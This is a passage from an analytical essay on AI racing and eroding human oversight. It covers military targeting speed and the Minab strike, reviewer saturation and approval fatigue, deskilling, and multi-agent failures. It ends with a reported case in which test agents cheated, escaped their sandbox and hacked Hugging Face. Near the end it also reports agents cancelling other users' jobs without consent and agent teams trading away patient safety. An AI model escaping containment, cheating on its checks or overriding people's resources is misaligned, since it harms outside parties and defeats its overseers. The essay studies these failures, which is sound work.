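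- **The extra speed makes the country safer overall.** He replies that deregulation also makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control more likely.

The first reply, that rivals copy each other quickly, weakens premise 1, that rivals gain from being first, but does not refute it. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage within weeks, even a short lead would be very valuable, and a narrow gap would make both sides more desperate. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so we can't infer from the pace of copying so far whether a short lead in it would matter that much.

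The second reply is weak when applied to the strictest safety measures. Abiri notes that much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules, and OpenAI's tighter security in 2026 was expensive and delayed its research. The third reply is stronger because a government can accept that regulation is expensive and slows its companies down, and still conclude that the added danger of moving faster outweighs the benefit.

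### How belief in a race can create one

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of the idea that a race is under way. Abraham and colleagues' model illustrates how that idea can be dangerous even if it is false. With the numbers used earlier and a shared harm of 40, each country gets 60 if both are careful and 20 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 44 and the careful country gets −4.

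Suppose that China would prefer to be careful, but the United States thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China is accelerating. For the United States, accelerating is worth 32 on average and staying careful is worth 28, so it accelerates. China now gets 20 by accelerating and −4 by staying careful, so it accelerates too. Each country ends up with 20 instead of the 60 it would have had if both had stayed careful, and American officials conclude that they were right about China. With these numbers, the race starts whenever the United States thinks the chance that China is accelerating is above 40 per cent.

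Belief in a race can also weaken people in each country who argue for caution. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended a meeting in Shanghai around the time of its release, reported that a Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for those in China who wanted safety guardrails. Rhodium Group, a research firm, sees a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation reinforce each other.

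So far, though, talk of a race has been slow to produce one. American companies and officials have talked about a race with China since 2017, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022. If China's government still isn't racing to AGI, as critics of the race story argue, then years of this talk have not been enough to make it start. Either Chinese leaders don't find the talk convincing, or they lack the chips to act on it, which would not be reassuring.

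### If only one side is racing

Even if only the United States were racing, the main danger would remain, because American companies would still be racing each other and a catastrophe at one of them could hurt people everywhere. China couldn't prevent this by being careful. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Chinese Communist Party sees a hurried American company as the most likely source of an uncontrollable AI system, and a bigger threat than any Chinese developer.

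If China isn't about to build superintelligence, however, the United States could reduce the danger much more easily. Tan's argument that waiting achieves nothing wouldn't apply, because it assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. The United States could reduce the risk by regulating its own companies, without needing a treaty or having to trust Beijing.

The larger its lead, the longer the United States could hold them back without being overtaken. Chinese companies that want AGI might catch up during a long American pause even if their government has other priorities. The United States would therefore need to watch for signs that China had started racing, such as a sudden concentration of computing power. It would take needless risks if it wrongly believed that China was racing, and it could lose its lead if it failed to notice a real race.

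The United States could also share what it learns about keeping AI under control. During the Cold War it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want its enemy's missiles launched by mistake or by a rogue officer. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same logic applies to alignment research, since no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. But some safety techniques also make AI more useful, so sharing them could help a rival build more powerful systems.

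## Military use: when faster decisions leave less time for human judgment

Armed forces have a more immediate reason than companies to act quickly, because the side that strikes first may destroy the weapons that would have hit back. AI shortens the "kill chain", the steps between detecting a target and attacking it. In one of those steps, a person checks that the target is what it seems to be. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre warned that competition over speed could leave no time for this check, even if no government wanted that.

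### How the human check shrinks

Suppose two armies each take 30 minutes to strike a missile launcher after detecting it. Analysts need 20 minutes to assemble the intelligence, and an officer spends 10 minutes judging it.

1. The first army buys AI that assembles the intelligence in 2 minutes. It can now strike in 12 minutes, before the other side's launchers fire.
2. The second army buys similar AI, and the first loses its advantage.
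3. Most of the remaining time belongs to the officer, so the first army cuts the review from 10 minutes to 2 and strikes in 4.
4. The second army does the same. Neither is ahead, and officers on both sides have time to approve a recommendation but not to question it.

After buying the AI, the first army could have kept to 30 minutes and given its officer 28 of them. The AI itself therefore didn't reduce the officer's time, but the enemy's speed makes keeping to 30 minutes dangerous.

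Given the limits of AI in 2021, Scharre thought people and machines would make the best decisions together. But a system that makes worse decisions can still win if it makes them faster. When he was US deputy secretary of defence, Robert Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' "Terminators" could decide faster, "even if they're bad".

People can have three roles in such decisions, and the main difference is what happens when they run out of time.

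| Role | What the person does | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | Weighs the evidence and chooses whether to attack | No attack |
| Can veto | Watches the system and can stop an attack | The attack goes ahead |
| Is only informed | Learns what the system has done | The attack has already happened |

Military writers often describe a person's role as in, on or out of the loop. An officer's formal role can differ from her real one. If she must approve every strike but has two minutes for each, she can do little more than veto obvious mistakes.

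Armed forces already automate some close defence of ships and bases because incoming missiles leave too little time for a person to decide. Scharre thinks extending that automation to other parts of war would be a much bigger step.

### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Air Force officer Patricia Brennan wrote in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Maven Smart System supported almost all the strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to suggest and rank targets.

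A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. Over the 38 days, the average was about one every four minutes.

But 86 seconds is not how long people spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and do much of the work in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a target list that the US military had compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers normally check targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 100 reviewers divided 1,000 targets among themselves and each worked for 10 hours, each target would get an hour of review.

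The figure is more realistic when very few people do the checks. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs the war, has cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one. One person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each, while ten people would have more than 14 minutes. The Trump administration had already ended the Pentagon's wider programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025 (Allam, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, 2026). Governments can therefore weaken human review by cutting staff as well as by speeding up the work.

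### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) put the total death toll at 156, while Iranian state media reported 168. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

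Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to an official cited in a CNN report carried by KEYT. The Pentagon hadn't published any by 26 November, so most of what is known about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

Those officials described an error that was years old. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a military site. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that walls and separate entrances had since divided the school from the base. Satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of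 American press reports.

Officials also had warnings that might have led them to catch the error. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that the military ignored the alerts for "expediency".

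Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much (summarised in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). This may be automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, some staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

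In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reached the harsher conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a US war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission said US forces had acted recklessly by relying on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Relying on an unverified tip about a commander is a different failure from relying on an old database entry, though both could have contributed.

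None of this evidence suggests that an AI system escaped human control. Pentagon officials say Maven doesn't select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a person made the final decision in Minab. The failure was that the analyst's record of the changes didn't reach the main database.

The Minab case can't show that AI or its speed caused the deaths. Even with a whole day, a reviewer who checked only the database would have seen the same wrong label. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that US forces commonly relied on outdated imagery. In 1988, long before such software existed, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The best evidence that haste mattered in Minab is the account of ignored alerts, but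 it comes from anonymous sources.

Minab is also not good evidence about racing, because the United States was much stronger than Iran and chose the pace of its opening attack. Armed forces may therefore hurry even when no equally fast rival forces them to.

People could still correct the system, but only after the strike had killed the children. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir then made dozens of changes to it, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the military's main databases.

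### Can AI improve military judgment?

Cooper said in March that AI helped US leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Some of the benefits don't involve choosing targets. A faster warning, for example, can save an aircrew without taking a decision away from anyone. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time to send threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to Brennan.

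AI could also catch errors like the one in Minab. The Decoder reported that some targeting experts want software to compare military databases with services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. Albergotti argues that a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. This is a strong argument for using AI to check targets, but it doesn't justify giving people less time to act on the results.

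Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent such harm and so don't get them. He said AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up existing errors. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said operators have very little time to review targets, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, but the war was still going on in November.

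AI could make strikes more precise and still increase the number of mistakes if it lets an army strike more targets. If an army strikes 200 targets a day and 1 per cent are wrong, it makes two mistakes a day. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army strike 1,000 targets a day, the army makes five.

AI may also be less accurate than people. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are too old to show how well Maven works now, but they show that the military was developing a fast system while it was still less accurate than people.

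### Flash war

If both sides automate, their systems could escalate a conflict before anyone understands what is happening. Scharre compares this danger to flash crashes in financial markets, in which trading programs that act in milliseconds contribute to sudden, extreme price changes. The military version is often called a flash war.

For example, suppose one country's drone jams a foreign radar that is tracking it. The other country's defence system treats the jamming as the start of an attack and fires. The first country's ships then automatically fire at the launch site. Each system has followed its instructions, but the two countries are fighting before either president has been involved. The fighting may also be hard to stop, because the forces act faster than their leaders can decide.

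Stock exchanges limit flash crashes with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. A regulator can impose them on every trader, but no authority can force rival states to pause in the same way. A country could program its own weapons to pause, but it would fear that the enemy would keep firing.

Flash war remains a hypothesis. The war in Iran didn't test it, because Maven supported human decisions and was not exchanging fire with an automated opponent. Ships and aircraft take time to move, which may give leaders a chance to intervene. Cyberattacks and missiles already in range allow much less time. The comparison with markets may understate the danger, because missile strikes, unlike mistaken trades, can't be cancelled afterward.

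### Commitments to keep people in charge

Governments have promised human control most clearly for nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions to use them. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China in November 2024.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They point to the Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Automation might similarly appeal to weaker states that are losing ground to their rivals.

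A promise that a person will decide doesn't guarantee that person enough time or good information. A president may have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If AI produces both the warning and the recommended response, the president still decides but may have no way to check either. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AI might make more rational decisions than people. But they cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, an AI that assumed its opponent was perfectly rational might have made mistakes that the officials avoided.

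Commitments on other autonomous weapons are weaker, and no treaty dedicated to them is in force. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding agreement by 2026. But the main talks, held in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons, work by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it didn't require a person to approve every strike.

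Even a stricter rule would be hard to verify. The same drone could wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on its software. Counting drones wouldn't show inspectors how each one was set, and an owner could change the setting as soon as the inspectors left.

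## Why human review falls behind as AI does more

The officers in the two-army example lost their review time because an enemy forced them to act faster. Reviewers can also fall behind without an enemy, because their working day stays the same length however much AI work they have to check. Premise 4 of the racing argument is that the need for oversight grows faster than its supply. The supply depends on how much time people have, how closely they pay attention, and whether they know the work well enough to spot a mistake.

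### Too many actions to check

Suppose an insurance company runs 50 AI agents, each of which takes 400 consequential actions a day, such as paying a claim or changing a customer's policy. An employee who spends two minutes checking each action can review 240 in an eight-hour day, or 1.2 per cent of the 20,000 the agents take.

She couldn't keep up with even one agent, since checking its 400 actions would take her more than 13 hours. Once her day is full, every further action goes unchecked, a problem known as oversight saturation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists it among the ways that multi-agent systems can fail.

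The company could make its agents wait for the reviewer's approval, but the 50 agents would then complete only 240 actions a day in total. Checking every action promptly would take 84 reviewers, more than one for each agent. If its competitors let their agents act without waiting, the company will be tempted to do the same.

Suppose she picks actions at random and recognises every bad one she sees. If she checks a share f of the actions and k of them are bad, her chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With one bad action in the day, that chance is 1.2 per cent. With ten it is about 11 per cent, and with a hundred about 70 per cent. Catching one of the hundred is very useful if they all come from the same fault, because she can then stop the agents and have it repaired, but if the mistakes are unrelated, the other 99 still get through.

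The table compares several ways the company could improve on this, assuming a day on which the agents would take ten bad actions if they kept their original permissions.

| Arrangement | Chance of checking any one bad action | Chance of catching at least one | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, random checks | 1.2% | 11% | 9.9 |
| Ten reviewers, random checks | 12% | 72% | 8.8 |
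| One reviewer, software picks out risky actions | 19% | 89% | 8.1 |
| One reviewer, random checks, narrower permissions | 12% | 12% | 0.9 |

In the third row, software marks the 5 per cent of actions that look riskiest, which include eight of the ten bad ones, and the reviewer checks 240 of the 1,000 marked actions. She catches more bad actions than ten colleagues checking at random would. But this works only if the software can detect bad actions. If all ten looked routine, it would mark none of them and she would miss them all, so she should spend some of her time on random checks.

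In the last row, the company removes permissions until the agents can take only a tenth as many consequential actions, and the number of bad actions falls from ten to one. The reviewer is hardly more likely to catch a mistake, but far fewer get through because most can no longer happen. However, the agents also do less useful work, which a company trying to outpace its rivals will be reluctant to accept.

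Real agents may take far fewer actions that need checking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, where a tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. If the insurance company's agents had the same share, the reviewer could check all 160 irreversible actions in under five and a half hours.

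She would still need a way to find those 160, and a reversible mistake can do a lot of harm if nobody notices it in time. The figure is only an estimate, because Claude classified the actions and saw each one in isolation. People appeared to be involved in some way in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

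### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Some systems act so fast that they do damage before anyone can check even a sample of their actions. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American brokerage firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published its findings as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

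A few days earlier, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that program on. The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares, and nobody had tested whether the program still stopped.

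The server received 212 customer orders and kept trading, making more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. At that rate, it made roughly 178,000 trades in the two minutes that the insurance reviewer spends on one action.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't block orders. They couldn't quickly work out where the position was coming from, and Knight had no procedure for halting the software when it malfunctioned. As Wiener had warned could happen, staff who could have stopped the software didn't understand soon enough that they should.

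The case is strong evidence against relying on people to watch a fast system, but weaker evidence that such systems can't be controlled. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the trading much sooner, and Knight has used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The SEC (2013) criticised the firm when announcing a $12 million settlement, saying it had mostly checked that its existing controls worked instead of asking how the software might malfunction.

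Automatic limits are easier to set for trading than for most of what AI agents do. Knight could have expressed its limit in dollars. An insurance company can also cap the size of a payment, but it could not use a simple number to detect that an agent has started rejecting valid claims.

### Reviewers who stop looking

A reviewer with plenty of time may still approve a bad action. One reason is automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine, which may have affected staff using Maven before the Minab strike. Another is approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains that people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Unlike automation bias, approval fatigue can lead even a reviewer who is suspicious of an agent to click "yes" without reading.

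The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write and run software for users. Until recently, it asked by default for permission before each action. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 3 per cent of the actions were bad.

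Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, though the sessions with many requests may also have differed in other ways. But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even near the start.

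If the insurance reviewer did only as well as these testers, she would recognise 13.6 per cent of the bad actions she reviewed. Her chance of catching at least one of ten bad actions would fall from 11 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

Real users might do better than the testers, who had little to lose because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing human approval with its automated check. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which should have made them more careful than usual.

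Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before starting work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of requests to take individual actions. Many of the rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a concern about safety. The gap still suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones. However, an agent may not follow the plan a user has approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

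They also point out that the person approving an agent's actions is usually the person who wants the job finished. Stopping to investigate delays that person's own work. Competition gives employers a reason to set output targets, which can make this worse. Among Anthropic's business customers who adopted the automated check, users completed about 25 per cent more code changes. Those users may have been more productive anyway, but a manager who sees that figure will find it hard to justify approving every step by hand.

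### How much people let agents do alone

Many users have already stopped approving each action. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40 per cent of the time. The longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The median stretch was about 45 seconds.

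By June 2026, half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic, users spend an average of about 20 hours a week with the tool, so habits formed there affect a large part of their working lives.

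Experienced users still supervise Claude. They interrupted it in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be a better use of their attention. They may also have less need to intervene. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

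The interruptions are only modest evidence of good oversight, though. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). People who interrupt for these reasons are following the work, but they may still miss a dangerous command. The study also compared users with different amounts of experience, and those who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the beginning.

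Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when the model is unsure, but not when it makes a mistake it doesn't recognise.

A law can require a reviewer's presence much more easily than their attention. The European Union's AI Act says that the people overseeing high-risk systems must be able to notice anomalies, guard against automation bias and override the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. They add that many agents may not count as high-risk. The EU has postponed the rules for those that do until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

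### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer also needs to know what good work looks like, and people mostly learn that by doing the work. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the resulting problem, mainly in industrial plants. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the machine can't, including emergencies. But an operator who rarely runs the plant by hand loses the skill to do so, and when the machine fails, the situation is likely to be unusually difficult.

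Bainbridge also saw that the problem could stay hidden for years. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned by running it manually, so they could still step in, but their successors would not have that experience. The more reliable the machine, the less practice operators get, and the more their employer has to spend on training them for an event that may never happen.

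Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, the decline can feed on itself:

1. An agent does the work, and the user only approves it.
2. The user gets less practice and gradually loses track of how the work fits together.
3. Unable to judge the work properly, the user relies on superficial signs, such as a fluent summary or code that passes its tests.
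4. The developer treats these approvals as evidence of success and uses them in training, which produces agents whose work is easier to approve but not necessarily better.

The evidence for this chain is uneven. Human feedback is already common in AI training, but Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a possibility, not something they have observed. Much of their evidence about declining skills comes from people who used AI to write essays or answer questions, not from people who supervised agents. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, which doesn't directly measure whether those people could catch an agent's mistakes.

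Some people think the decline is temporary and that users will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This difference makes adaptation harder but not impossible. Their other reply, that AI is changing too fast for people to adjust, seems stronger to me, because a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may have to start again with the next.

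*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to measure lost skill in experienced professionals. It covers four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel by highlighting suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. Doctors then used the AI in some examinations but not in others, so the researchers could test how well they did without it.

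The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before doctors started using the AI with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

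The study couldn't show that using AI caused the decline, because it didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without it. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier or their patients may have been different. Doctors who had the AI's help in the second period found adenomas in about 25 per cent of examinations, also below the earlier rate. If the patients had been similar and the AI had worked as intended, the rate should have risen, so either the doctors' own skill had fallen by more than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed at the clinics. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, though doctors could stop searching as carefully in that time.

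Employers can help reviewers keep up their skills and attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers regularly do the work without AI, take breaks, and write down their own judgment before they see the agent's. An employer could also plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If a team caught 7 out of 50 planted errors, its manager would know that the team's approvals meant little.

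These measures take paid time away from production. Monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers could misuse the results. Competition discourages these measures because a company that skips them saves money immediately and may not notice the skills it loses for years.

### When agents work in groups

Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents. Reviewers then have to understand how the agents interact as well as what each one does. If 50 agents can all message each other, they form 1,225 pairs. A failure can arise from the interaction between two agents even if each has done its own part correctly.

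*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One task was to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to no more than $1,000.

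An agent couldn't meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharging a patient cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients meant spending an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

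Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, long studied in human bystanders, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The agents kept to their own parts of the program, and the teams were less likely to test the whole program. When teams did discover that it was missing sick patients, they were also less likely to try to fix it. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted statistically for 84 per cent of the average gap, but this is a correlation. The AI model that labelled these behaviours had to support its labels with quotations, but it had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased it.

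Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program.

The results were less clear in a second task, which was to recommend news articles when the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, about 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

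A company that runs every agent in a team can at least put one of them in charge. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent acting for several people with groups in which each agent acts for a different person and all of them draw on a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar.

In the computing task, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with jobs to run, and the budget was too small to run them all. Groups of agents running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64 per cent. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent for one OpenAI model and from 66 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

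Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A manager who looked only at overall results would therefore have missed the interference or even rewarded it. However, the researchers used another AI model to judge consent and didn't check its judgments against people's.

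More information didn't always solve the problem. In the clinic task, each agent tried to get an urgent appointment for one patient, and the facts showing the urgency sometimes arrived over several calls. In 80 per cent of the cases where Opus 5 groups failed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. Clearer instructions helped much more. With rules such as booking an urgent patient the same day and finishing the booking before ending the call, the groups' success rate across all scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent.

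Paliskara and colleagues measured poor coordination, not loss of control, and the groups' failures were mostly undramatic. But the paper's remedies require someone who can set rules for the whole group. Reid and colleagues point out that no single organisation can do this when the agents belong to different organisations. A company that supervises its own agents carefully may still be unable to see or correct what happens between them and a competitor's agents.

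### Beyond coding

Much of the evidence about how people supervise agents comes from software development, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study. Coding is unusual because programmers can run tests and find many errors quickly. A lawyer checking an agent's advice has no such test, so people in other fields might catch even fewer mistakes. Or they might catch more, since a doctor who is legally responsible for a patient has better reason to read carefully than a paid tester. Researchers could find out by repeating the planted-command experiment in a hospital or a bank.

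The claim that review will keep deteriorating until people can't take over extrapolates much further from the evidence. The data cover one session for Anthropic's testers and about six months for the Polish doctors. Skills might keep declining for years, or level off once people settle into working partly with AI and partly without it.

The insurance company arithmetic is more certain, but it applies only to checking actions one at a time. That method can already fail with a single busy agent, and no realistic amount of hiring would make it work if companies ran thousands. Premise 4 is about oversight as a whole, so it holds only if other methods fall behind too, including narrow permissions, automatic limits like those Knight lacked, and AI systems that check other AI systems.

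## A documented case: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

During internal tests of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't realise for nine days that its own agents were responsible. It already had AI systems that monitored other AI systems, but it wasn't running them on these tests.

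Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the main outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis and could remove confidential information from what they published.

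### What the agents did

In the test, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work separately, but they all used the same service for installing software.

Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found each other through the shared service. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden text, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, and they hoped to find clues about the program at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the break-in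 couldn't have improved their scores.

Most of the attack came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models people download.

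### Almost eight weeks of warning signs

OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below. The last column shows the number of days from each date to 20 July, when the company linked its agents to the break-in.

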